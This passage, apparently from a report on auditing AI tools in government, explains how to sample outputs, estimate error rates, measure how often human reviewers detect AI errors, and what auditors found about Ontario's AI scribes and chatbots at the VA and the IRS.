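The unweighted error rate in the sample is 11%, but the estimate for all referrals is 42 out of 1,200, or 3.5%. The team probably found more errors than it would have in a purely random sample of 100, and it can still estimate the overall rate. But the estimate is less stable, because each error among the ordinary files counts as 22. Had the team found none there, the estimate would have been 1.7%, and with two it would have been 5.3%. Henderson and colleagues also found that the more they aimed their sample at high-risk returns, the more their estimate of the total varied.

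Weighting can greatly change a measured error rate. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) examined AI translations from Pali, the classical language of early Buddhist texts. It found major errors in 6.9% of a sample that overrepresented difficult passages. Weighting the results to represent the whole collection reduced the rate to 2.9%. In the riskiest group, the rate was 28%.

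Metzger also had a panel of AI models score each translation for risk. Reading only the riskiest 10% would have caught 81.6% of the major errors, whereas reading a random 10% would have caught about a tenth. Most of the labels behind that figure came from AI judges that had a human translation to consult, though Metzger checked 500 items personally. The scores were clearly worse when the judging models were no stronger than the translators. A team that read only the riskiest 10% would miss the other 18% of major errors and would not know how many it had missed.

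Since 2019 the IRS has mostly used two separate samples. One has 1,500 returns drawn at random from subgroups, so that any return could be selected, and the other has 2,500 returns chosen because they are likely to need a large correction. An agency auditing AI summaries could start the same way, since this avoids the weighting and only the random sample has to be representative.

### How visible different errors are

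The formulas apply only to errors that the reviewer could recognise from the material at hand, and some errors are much easier to recognise this way than others.

| Error | How it comes to light | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | Comparing one number with the source | The output and the right page |
| Invented citation | Looking up the reference | A catalogue or search engine |
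| Omission | Reading the whole source | The full case file |
| Bias | Comparing many outputs | Enough cases from each group, or paired test files |
| Repeated fault | Sorting errors by type of case | The template, topic or rule behind each error |
| Drift | Comparing error rates over time | Earlier samples marked to the same standard |

Some wrong figures are obvious even without the source. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) describes a tool that checks fields in application forms. On average, 76% of its results needed no manual review, because they were either correct or contained an error evaluators could recognise at once, such as a misplaced digit. Evaluators would not notice a plausible amount taken from the wrong year as easily.

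Invented citations are easy to check but also easy to overlook, because they look real. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a report on shortages of nurses and doctors for a Canadian provincial government. The report cited several studies that do not exist, under the names of real researchers. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases of AI text or citations in official or quasi-official documents. An auditor who looks up every reference in a sampled report would catch invented citations in a few minutes each, without needing to know the subject.

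Omissions take far longer to find and may well be more common. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences of AI-written medical notes. The rate was 1.47% for invented content and 3.45% for omissions. A reviewer who reads only part of a note may see only some kinds of error. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, which tested two older OpenAI models on 100 hospital visits, found that different types of error seemed to occur in different parts of a summary.

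Bias can be invisible even to someone who reads the whole file. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) swapped the person's gender in copies of 617 care records from a London council and had several models summarise both versions. Gemma, an open model that Google released in 2024, described one man as having been treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19". In its summary of the otherwise identical record about a woman, these became "health complications". That phrase is vague but true, so a reviewer checking her summary for mistakes might well pass it.

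The pattern appeared only in the totals. Gemma used the word "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, across about 3,700 summaries of each. In a sample of 100 summaries of each, that would be about ten against seven or eight, a gap that chance could easily produce. Comparing summaries of real men and women would be harder still, because their needs may differ. Swapping the gender avoids this problem, but the auditor must be able to run the tool, not just read its finished outputs. Llama 3, a Meta model from the same year, showed no such difference, so an agency can't assume that a result for one model holds for another.

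A repeated fault affects every similar case. If a policy lookup tool has an outdated income limit, every letter that mentions the limit will be wrong. Finding one such error in a sample is a reason to search all similar letters, but repeated faults also make a clean sample weaker evidence than it looks. Kaur gives the standard correction, which divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each cluster and ρ measures how alike they are. Suppose a team checks 200 letters, 25 from each of eight templates. If ρ is 0.1, they count as about 59 independent letters. If every letter from a template shares the same faults, ρ is 1 and they count as only eight. Lijo reports 140 AI briefs about company accounts with no errors, which puts the error rate below 2.1% by the rule of three. Lijo calls it generous to count the briefs as 140 independent cases, because they came from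 only 20 sets of documents.

### Detecting drift

It takes far more cases to show that an error rate has changed than to show that it is low. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, with an 80% chance of success, takes about 3,679 cases in each of the two groups compared. Detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1% takes just as many. Larger changes take fewer cases to detect. By the same formula, a rise from 10% to 20% would need about 155 cases in each group, and one from 15% to 20% would need about 710. A team that checks 50 summaries a month will notice if a tool breaks, but a modest decline could go on for a year or more before the team had checked enough cases to confirm it.

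When the agency knows that the model has changed, it can check the new version with less work by running the same old files through both versions and comparing the results with reference answers it already has. Because the files are the same, any difference comes from the tool, not from a change in the mix of cases. The agency still needs a regular random sample, because this comparison does not show how the new version handles new kinds of case, and the agency won't know to run it if a vendor changes the model without telling anyone. GAO's guidance for federal agencies includes deciding how much drift is acceptable. It is best to decide this before the results come in, when nobody yet has a reason to explain them away.

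### Rare and severe errors

NHIMG's *Why does sampling create problems in AI governance and compliance?*, an article on a security training website, argues that sampling is the wrong tool for the errors that matter most, because the worst failures are rare and will go undetected if only a fraction of outputs is checked. The article offers no data, but the arithmetic partly supports this claim.

If a severe error occurs once in 10,000 summaries and the Barring Service checks 200 summaries a month, it would have a 21% chance of seeing at least one such error in a year. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, it would need to check nearly 30,000 summaries, more than two years of its entire output, and find no such error. Kaur shows that a clean sample does little to distinguish between tools when error rates are low. If one tool errs 1% of the time and another 0.5%, a clean sample of 520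 is about 14 times as likely with the better tool as with the worse one. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely.

But severe errors are sometimes common enough for a small sample to find. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, 44% of the invented statements, or about 0.65% of all sentences, could have affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment. If errors fell independently, about one 20-sentence note in eight would contain such a statement, and a random sample of 50 notes would almost certainly include at least one of those notes. A new tool may have severe faults this common, and an agency that skipped sampling because it assumed the worst errors were rare would miss them. The objection holds only when the error rate p is so low that 3/p exceeds the number of cases the agency can check.

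Below that rate, the agency can create the rare situation instead of waiting for it. A team could put an earlier complaint on page 41 of each of 50 test files, vary the wording, and count how many summaries mention it. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a bad model fails a test 90% of the time and a good one fails it 10% of the time. Passing that test once gives as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary cases with a 0.1% error rate. Those percentages are invented, and a real team would have to measure them. Planted files cover only failures that someone has imagined, and they don't show how often such files arrive.

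Researchers have also developed ways to estimate how often a model will fail on a given input. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that some prompts produce a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts. Its method draws answers from a second model that is more prone to the failure, then weights the results to correct for this, much as an auditor weights a targeted sample. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses no second model and instead repeatedly shifts effort to partly written answers that seem likely to fail. Both methods need a way to recognise the failure automatically, which is difficult when the failure is a missing complaint. They also require access to the model that an agency buying a finished product may not have.

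If a single missed error would be intolerable, no sample is enough. NHIMG sensibly recommends checking nearly all high-risk outputs and sampling the rest. For a barring referral, that means a caseworker reads the file itself every time, in addition to the audit.

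## How often human reviewers notice AI errors

The sample sizes above are correct only if the reviewer catches every error. Real reviewers miss some, so an audit will tend to underestimate the error rate. If a tool gets a share *p* of its outputs wrong and the reviewer catches a share *s* of those errors, the measured error rate will average s × p. To claim an error rate below p using the rule of three, the team therefore needs about 3/(s × p) cases with no detected errors, instead of 3/p.

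If a perfect reviewer finds no errors in 300 summaries, the Barring Service can put its error rate below 1%. If the reviewer catches only a third of errors, the same result puts the rate below 3%, or 36 of the month's 1,200 summaries, and the quality team would need 900 summaries with no errors found to bring that limit down to 1%. A larger sample helps only with errors the reviewer has some chance of noticing, and a reviewer who never opens page 41 will miss every omission from that page.

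Human reviewers may catch fewer than a third of AI errors. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages containing planted errors. They caught about a quarter to a third of the factual errors and about the same share of the omissions, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). AI reviewers, which a later section covers, were worse at catching omissions in particular.

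Missed errors also distort an institution's records. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, notes that institutions respond only to the errors their reviewers detect. If 60 of 1,200 summaries are faulty and reviewers catch 60% of them, they log 36 errors and miss 24. If overwork then cuts the share they catch to 30%, they log 18 and miss 42. A manager reading the log would conclude that the tool was making half as many errors. Some evidence suggests that time pressure makes reviewers miss more errors. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who got less time per application after a promotion. They then searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

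Reviewers also flag some correct outputs as errors. If *p* is the true error rate, *s* is the share of errors reviewers catch, and *f* is the share of correct outputs they wrongly flag, the audit's measured error rate will be *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*). With a true error rate of 1%, a reviewer who catches half the errors and wrongly flags 2% of the correct outputs would report about 2.5%. A second reading of the flagged outputs removes most false alarms but finds none of the missed errors, because nobody rereads the outputs that passed.

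### The invented references in Deloitte's report

Reviewers can miss even errors that take a minute to confirm. In 2025 Australia's employment department published a review of the automated system it uses to penalise jobseekers. The review, written by the consultancy Deloitte for an agreed fee of about A$440,000, cited works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, became suspicious because it credited a colleague with an unfamiliar book outside her field. Rudge found about 20 errors and alerted the media. In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed the use of an OpenAI model, and Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

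Deloitte and the department could both have looked up the references before publication. Their staff may have read the review for its argument and recommendations, which the department said the corrections did not change. A careful reader with that purpose can still miss almost all invented sources. Academic reviewers miss them too. Naito cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at two leading computer science conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, contained at least two references that were probably invented. An institution that wants references checked has to assign that task explicitly, since a general instruction to review the document may not cover it.

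### When the right answer is on the page

Automation bias is a different problem, because it can affect reviewers who have everything they need to see the error. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested for it in 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were right, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The proposed grade was always wrong, because the exercise had either four right answers and deserved an 8, or one right answer and deserved a 2. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had proposed the grade and half that an AI had. Each teacher then gave their own grade.

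| The proposed 5 was | Said to come from a colleague | Said to come from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (the exercise deserved 8) | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Too lenient (the exercise deserved 2) | 1.9 | 1.8 |

*Average distance between the teacher's grade and the deserved grade, in points*

The AI label made a clear difference only when the grade was too harsh. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.3 points, or 22% of the distance under the human label. For lenient grades, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

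The error that remained under both labels matters more for planning an audit. A teacher who left the 5 in place would have been 3 points off. The average teacher was 1.4 to 1.9 points off, even with the right answers on the same page. Most of this error came from anchoring on the grade already there, whoever had supplied it, and the AI label added a little more. The averages do not give a value for s, because they could result from half the teachers correcting the grade fully or from all of them correcting it halfway.

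The effect of the AI label seemed strongest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but the researchers advise caution about the differences between groups. They attribute most of the effect to the teachers' belief that the AI was competent, which is less convincing because the teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's even when the grade was harsh. The exercise was also a single invented case, with nothing at stake for a real student. Real grading is harder because teachers don't get a list of right answers, and the researchers accept that this could make them more deferential or more independent.

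### The European Commission's experiment

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the European Commission's research centre, examined decisions for which nobody supplies the right answer. The researchers first asked 528 people to add up numbers against the clock and to decide how much of a loan to repay, then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "fair" model, unlike the "generic" one, did not use the person's gender or nationality. 1,411 hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany then each made 12 choices between two applicants. A third of them had advice from the fair model, a third had advice from the generic model and a third had none. The professionals earned more when the applicants they chose had done better.

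The professionals followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the model was biased, Gaudeul and colleagues reported in a conference abstract. That is only slightly more than the 50% agreement expected from choosing at random between the two options. The researchers describe the result as *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to disregard a machine's advice. Most of the professionals would have earned more by always following the AI.

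Even this weak influence changed who got the job or the loan. Without advice, the professionals favoured women. The fair model's advice removed that preference, and the generic model's advice made them favour men, although the researchers had warned them that relying on that model could lead to discrimination. Human review works as a safeguard only if people reject bad advice more often than good advice, and these professionals rejected both equally often.

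The experiment is weaker evidence about errors. Nobody asked the professionals to look for faulty advice, and the generic model predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (about 91% against 84.5%). Following the generic model was discriminatory, but it was not a mistake by the measure that determined their pay. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether a caseworker would notice a wrong date in a summary.

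### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Every grade that the Greek teachers reviewed was wrong, whereas a tool in daily use is mostly right. Psychologists have found that errors are harder to catch when they are rare. In *visual search* experiments, people look for a target among similar objects, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. They miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rarer, which is called the *low-prevalence effect*.

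In a simulated baggage check, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that in many experiments the miss rate rose from 10% to 30 or 40% when targets became rarer and nothing else changed. Radiologists and airport security officers show the same pattern as novices.

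One leading explanation for why people miss rare targets is that when they expect to find nothing, they stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they call something a target. Attention also matters. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to mind wandering, based on 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays.

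A more accurate tool can still leave fewer errors after review, even if reviewers miss a larger share of them. If a tool's error rate is 10% and reviewers miss a tenth of the errors, 1% of outputs still contain an error after review. If a new version has an error rate of 1% and reviewers miss 40% of the errors, the figure is 0.4%. The tenfold drop in the tool's error rate therefore reduces the error rate after review by a factor of only 2.5.

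In at least one experiment, though, the final result did get worse. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave professional recruiters AI recommendations of varying quality. The 181 recruiters each assessed 44 applications, according to the blog post *Human-AI collaboration*, and had to judge maths skills that were not obvious from a CV. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one. They spent less time on each CV and accepted the recommendation more often, while those with the worse AI learned to work around its faults. The more experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference.

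It is uncertain how far the visual search findings apply to documents. Finding a letter T on a screen takes a few seconds, while checking a summary against a file can take half an hour and involves many kinds of error. Caruso and colleagues also describe several experiments in which the low-prevalence effect appeared only when people learned after each case whether they had been right. Without feedback, people in some classification tasks showed the opposite effect and began to count milder cases as targets.

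Most reviewers of AI output get little feedback, so an agency could see either pattern. If its reviewers start marking down clumsy phrasing because serious errors have become rare, the reported error rate will stay the same while the tool improves. The agency can test for this by mixing in some summaries from an earlier audit, without telling reviewers, and checking whether they get the same marks.

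### Why vigilance may cost more as AI improves

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton business school, argue that keeping reviewers alert becomes more expensive as AI gets more accurate. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox, and Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their argument. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

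Suppose a careful check takes effort that a reviewer values at £2 and catches 80% of errors, while approving the output unread takes no effort and catches none. The employer can't see which the reviewer did, so it pays a bonus for every output that turns out to be correct. If p is the probability that an output contains an error, checking raises the chance of a correct output by 0.8 × p, so it is worth the reviewer's effort only if the bonus is at least £2/(0.8 × p).

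| AI error rate | Smallest bonus per correct output that makes checking worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 10% | £25 |
| 1% | £250 |
| 0.1% | £2,500 |

The employer would pay this bonus on nearly every output, because nearly all of them are right even when nobody checks them. Yin and colleagues prove that random spot checks don't solve the problem if pay still depends only on whether the output is right. With a fixed reward for each correct output, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. More complicated reward schemes might slow the growth, but the payment still rises without limit as p approaches zero.

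Several assumptions drive this result:

- The employer cannot observe effort.
- Reviewers respond only to pay and the cost of effort.
- The employer can withhold a bonus but can't fine anyone.
- Reviewers cannot tell which outputs are likely to be wrong.

These assumptions only partly fit public institutions. Caseworkers earn a salary, many care about getting cases right, and a serious failure could end a career. A computer system can record whether someone opened the file. The last assumption depends on the tool. Wharton advises organisations to prefer AI that is predictably weak at certain tasks, so that people know where to look.

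In *Bias in the Loop*, a bonus for high accuracy made no meaningful difference to how well people reviewed AI suggestions. This could mean that money isn't what motivates reviewers, but the model also predicts that a small bonus will fail. The same experiment gives clearer evidence that effort matters. When participants had to type in the right value to flag an error, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. A review screen where approving takes one click but correcting requires filling in a form will probably have the same effect.

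Reviewers spend more time finding each error as an AI tool makes fewer of them, even if they need no incentive to check carefully. If each check takes five minutes and reviewers catch 80% of errors, finding one error takes about an hour when 10% of outputs are wrong and more than ten hours when 1% are.

### Reviewers who correct the machine

Other experiments have found reviewers who trust AI too little, which helps protect them from bad advice but also leads them to disregard some good advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and, on average, performed no better with them.

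People can also distrust a tool and still try less hard because of it. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants responded too little to the AI's predictions but made less effort when the AI was confident. The paper attributes the weak response mostly to participants' overconfidence in their own judgement.

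The most encouraging result comes from debt cases in which the person sued did not respond. Before a court rules for the creditor by default, someone should check that the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared reviewers working alone with reviewers who had an AI assistant that cited the relevant passages. Reviewers with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and spent over 25% less time on each requirement. They made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed at the time the lender wrote off the debt, and 48% fewer about the debtor's address.

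These experiments differ in ways that probably affect how many errors people notice. The radiologists examined the scans themselves, so they could compare their own view with the AI's. The court reviewers answered narrow questions and could check each answer against a cited passage. Frequent errors also make people more wary. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, by Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 577 people drew diagrams with an AI that made errors 10, 30 or 50% of the time, and those who saw more errors used it less. Frequent, obvious faults may also be why reviewers overruled Consult so often in the first campaign test. In *Bias in the Loop*, people who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors than people who favoured it.

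A caseworker who skims a long file after reading a fluent and usually accurate summary has few of these advantages. Citations would help the caseworker check what the summary contains, as they helped the court reviewers, but they wouldn't lead to a complaint that the summary omits. Reading the file before the summary would give the caseworker an independent view, but it would use up most of the time the summary was meant to save.

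### Measuring s with planted errors

An institution can measure its reviewers' detection rate by planting known errors and counting how many they find, instead of estimating the rate from experiments on teachers and radiologists. Many countries require such tests in airport security. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. It projects an image of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a real bag and tells the screener straight away if they spot it. In the US, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must retrain.

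Suppose an agency plants errors in 50 summaries and its reviewers find 30 of them. Its estimate of s is 60%, with a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If the same reviewers report an error rate of 2% in the ordinary sample, the corrected rate is 0.02/0.6, or 3.3%. The uncertainty in s gives a range of 2.7 to 4.3%, before counting the sampling error in the 2% figure.

The estimate holds only for errors like the planted ones. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering AI outputs to introduce errors or reusing old errors that people have corrected. Reviewers can sometimes spot an altered output because it looks artificial. Old errors are realistic, but earlier reviewers caught all of them, so they are probably easier to catch than average and would make s too high. Planting several kinds of error and reporting s separately for each is better, because a reviewer might catch 90%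 of wrong dates but 20% of omissions.

Planting errors can also change how people review. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T that appeared in a tenth of the displays. Students found more of the rare Ts in these ordinary displays when the researchers added 50 extra displays that all contained a T and gave feedback after each. With two different targets, the benefit was greater for the one that appeared more often in the extra displays. Reviewers who keep finding planted citations may therefore get better at spotting invented citations but not omissions.

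The students improved mainly because targets seemed more common, so a burst of planted errors may make reviewers more alert than usual, which would inflate the measured detection rate. An agency that wants to know its normal detection rate should spread a few planted errors over several months. A burst could help if the agency mainly wants to improve detection, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that bursts of frequent targets in an earlier experiment also increased false alarms.

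Employers could also use planted errors to avoid the payment problem. Yin and colleagues propose paying a bonus only when a reviewer catches one. In the earlier example, if 2% of outputs contain a planted error, a bonus of £125 makes a £2 check worthwhile (0.02 × 0.8 × £125 = £2). The employer would pay about £2 per output on average, however accurate the AI became. The scheme works only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones.

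An error planted in live casework could harm someone if the agency forgot to remove it. For something as serious as a barring referral, planting errors in copies that only the audit team sees would be safer, but this would measure only the auditors' detection rate. To measure the detection rate of the caseworkers who review summaries before use, the agency could use closed cases or have the system reveal each planted error as soon as the caseworker signs off.

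### Measuring s with double review

The other method is to have two people check the same outputs without seeing each other's marks. If reviewer B finds 16 real errors and reviewer A also found 8 of them, A seems to catch about half of all errors. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

| | Errors |
|---|---|
| Found by A | 20 |
| Found by B | 16 |
| Found by both | 8 |
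| Found by at least one | 28 |
| Estimated total (20 × 16 / 8) | 40 |

If the two reviewers read 400 summaries, A alone would report an error rate of 5%, while the estimate from both is 10%. That estimate includes about 12 errors that neither reviewer found.

The calculation assumes that an error A finds is no easier for B to find than any other error. In practice, both people tend to notice the obvious errors and overlook the subtle ones. This inflates the overlap, which makes the estimate of s too high and the estimated total too low. The team should therefore treat 40 as a minimum. If neither reviewer reads page 41, the errors there don't enter the calculation. The double review of Consult's mappings couldn't support an estimate like this, because both reviewers started from the tool's ticks.

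Double review can also catch more errors, depending on how the agency combines the reviewers' marks. If two reviewers each independently catch half the errors and the agency investigates anything either one flags, together they catch 75%. A majority vote can catch fewer errors than a single reviewer. If three reviewers each independently miss 60% of errors, the majority misses about 65%. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that pooling several people's labels mostly reduced mistakes. But in one of its studies, when only 10% of the images contained a target, individuals missed more than half of the targets and the pooled labels did no better.

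Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a second reader reduces the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss rare errors more often than common ones. Becker and colleagues warn that double reading may be too expensive for routine use. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with known cases inserted did not detect more cancers than double screening. To measure how often reviewers miss errors, however, an agency needs a second reader for only part of its audit sample. It can also plant a few omissions in the same batch to test for errors that both readers tend to miss.

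## What audit offices and inspectors find when they examine government AI

An institution that plants errors or double-checks a sample is examining its own work, while an outside auditor works for someone else, usually a legislature that wants to know whether a ministry is running its programmes properly. The auditor sets criteria (the standards the ministry should meet), gathers evidence of what the ministry does, and reports the shortfalls in public.

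For the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), audit staff drew up nine criteria from laws, policies and good practice elsewhere. Senior managers at the ministry in charge of AI accepted the criteria as suitable. Between January and November 2025, the staff interviewed officials, read procurement files and tested a selection of AI projects against the province's AI directive. The Auditor General sent the legislature ten recommendations with the government's replies in May 2026, and the office will follow up after two years.

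This was a system audit. Its criteria cover strategy, governance, security, staffing and training, but not how often an AI tool's output is wrong. The most alarming findings, however, are about wrong outputs, and they come from a test that the government's own buyers had run.

### Ontario's medical note-taking tools

An AI scribe turns a medical consultation into a draft note for the patient's record. Supply Ontario, the provincial procurement agency, approved 20 vendors to sell AI scribes to doctors and other health professionals. During the bidding, it gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals from two health organisations assessed the resulting notes.

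| Fault in the notes | Tools, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Invented content | 9 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 |
| Missed mental-health details in at least one test | 17 |
| Missed mental-health details in both tests | 6 |

Every approved tool made at least one of these errors. Some notes included blood tests or a referral to therapy that nobody in the recording had mentioned. Others included an invented finding of "no masses found", which is particularly dangerous because it looks like an exam result, and the next doctor may see no reason to repeat the exam.

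The tools passed anyway because accuracy made up little of the score. Vendors needed 371 of 530 points for approval. The accuracy of the notes was worth 20 points, or 4% of the total, while having a presence in Ontario was worth 159. No criterion had a minimum score, so a vendor could have scored zero for accuracy, system security and bias controls and still won approval.

The Auditor General of Ontario recommended giving these criteria more weight and setting minimum scores for them. Supply Ontario accepted the minimum scores but rejected the extra weight, arguing that its mandatory and technical criteria together already gave these criteria appropriate weight. The minimum scores matter more because the pass mark was 70%. Even if accuracy had been worth a quarter of the points, a vendor could have scored zero for it and passed with full marks elsewhere.

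Vendors also took the recordings away, produced the notes with their own software and signed a statement that they had not edited the results. A vendor could have run each recording several times and submitted the best note. If a tool gets the drug wrong in half its attempts, the best of four independent attempts will contain that error only about 6% of the time. The auditors raised this as a risk but did not report that any vendor had done it. If some did, their tools were worse than the results suggest. Supply Ontario says it will consider live demonstrations in future.

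The buyers accepted much else without evidence. Eleven of the 20 vendors supplied no outside security report or certificate, and vendors had to describe how they controlled bias but didn't have to show test results. The ministry also did not challenge a vendor's testing of a face-recognition service for people registering for online services. The vendor had tested it on 214 people, a group that its own report called "too small". The ministry now says that the rollout includes testing with a more diverse group of users, and that people can go in person instead.

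Staff also used AI that the government had not approved. Between April and August 2025, Microsoft Copilot Chat, the only approved generative AI website, accounted for 6% of staff's use of such sites. A quality team can't randomly sample drafts staff produced on websites it doesn't control. The ministry has since blocked the sites it considers high-risk.

### The reply that doctors check every note

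Supply Ontario did not dispute the test results in its formal replies. The main defence came from doctors in *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026), who said the audit had ignored their duty to review every note. They compared a scribe to dictation software or a medical student, whose work a doctor also has to correct.

The auditors did mention guidelines telling doctors to review the notes, so the criticism is not quite fair. They objected that the tools did not make doctors confirm that they had. Supply Ontario agreed to find out whether future tools could require this. Like the ten-second sign-off, a confirmation would leave a record but would not show that the doctor had read the note.

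Doctors checking an AI scribe's notes have an advantage over a caseworker checking a summary, because they were at the consultation. One geriatrician told Glauser about correcting a note that said a patient abstained from alcohol when the patient had two drinks a week. But a doctor who reviews notes at the end of a long day is checking them against memory. In a test by Biro and colleagues, physicians missed most of the errors planted in AI-drafted patient messages. Those messages were not notes of the physicians' own consultations, so doctors may do better with a scribe's notes, but Ontario has not measured how much better.

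Henry Li, an emergency physician who helped develop a scribe, said that the tests date from 2024 and models have improved a lot since. He is very likely right about the tools, so the 2024 results are a poor guide to the notes doctors get today. But this also means the province approved these products based on versions that vendors have probably replaced.

### What two test recordings can and cannot show

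The 60% figure for drug errors is the share of scribe tools that got a drug wrong, not the share of notes with that mistake. For missed mental-health details, though, the published figures are enough to estimate a rate per note. Eleven tools missed something in one test and six in both, so 23 of the 40 notes (58%) were incomplete.

That rate applies only to these two recordings, both of which included mental-health problems. A tool would have less opportunity to make the same mistake in a consultation about a sore knee. The 40 notes are also not 40 independent cases, because every tool processed the same two conversations. If an actor mumbled the name of a drug, a dozen tools may have got that word wrong.

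Each tool was tested on only two notes, so the results show very little about any single tool. If a tool made no errors in either note, the calculation behind the rule of three only puts its error rate below 78% with 95% confidence, because (1 − 0.78)² is about 0.05. If it made an error in one of the two, it could have almost any error rate. A clinic therefore can't use these results to choose the safest product.

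The test results are much better evidence about the group as a whole than about any one tool. If the tools recorded a wrong drug in only 1% of notes, each would have had about a 2% chance of doing so in two attempts, and the buyers would probably have seen one such tool or none, but they saw 12. A single awkward drug name could explain much of the difference, though real patients take drugs with awkward names too. The results were a good reason to delay approval and test further, but the buyers could not use them to estimate the error rate in everyday use.

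A larger test could have used the same recordings for every tool, so most of the work would have been marking the notes. With 100 varied recordings and 20 tools, clinicians would have had 2,000 notes to assess, which would take about 330 hours at ten minutes each. Once doctors are using a scribe, comparing a random sample of its notes with recordings of real consultations would be more informative, but this is possible only if patients agree to the clinic keeping the recordings.

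### Chatbots at the Department of Veterans Affairs

Each large US federal department has an inspector general, an independent official who investigates it and reports to its head and to Congress. The inspector general for Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national health service for former soldiers, examined two general-purpose chatbots that staff are allowed to use with patient information. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) concludes that the department provided them for clinical work without adequate safeguards.

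The department could not measure how much clinicians used the chatbots for patient care. The inspectors got some idea from an internal app where staff shared chatbot instructions. Of 135 instructions, 79 were clinical, and 56 of those were for writing clinical notes.

The department was also piloting an AI scribe, which it classed as "high-impact", a federal category that requires pre-deployment testing, monitoring and human oversight. It did not class the chatbots that way, although staff were using them for much the same task. The department's AI leaders compared the chatbots to search engines. VA OIG rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chatbot writes new text that can end up in a patient's record.

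The inspectors then searched the department's patient safety reports, of which staff submit about 180,000 a year, and found no mention of AI. This result is compatible with almost any error rate, because the reporting form had no category for AI and nobody could tell afterwards which notes a chatbot had helped to write. A safety manager who learned that a patient had received the wrong dose, for example, might record the harm without finding out that AI had drafted the note.

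The inspectors thought the risk serious enough to publish a warning, VA OIG's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in January, five months before the full report. In response, the department gave patient safety staff a seat on an AI committee and started work on adding an AI category to the reporting form. The new category will help only with errors that someone notices and traces to a chatbot. Labelling every AI-drafted note would be more useful, because a quality team could then draw a random sample. The department has promised guidance on testing and monitoring by April 2027.

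To illustrate the danger of errors in AI notes, VA OIG cited rates of invention and omission that Asgari and colleagues had measured elsewhere. It did not estimate how often the department's own AI notes are wrong. The inspectors themselves used one of the two chatbots, Copilot Chat, to go through interview transcripts and other evidence. They checked its output against the originals, which is the kind of pre-use review they wanted the department to organise.

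### Chatbots and missing test records at the IRS

*Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), by TIGTA, the inspector general who oversees the IRS, covers an automated chatbot and a live chat service for people who owe tax or have not filed a return. The chatbot gives preprogrammed answers, so it can't invent anything, but it can misinterpret a question or give an unhelpful answer.

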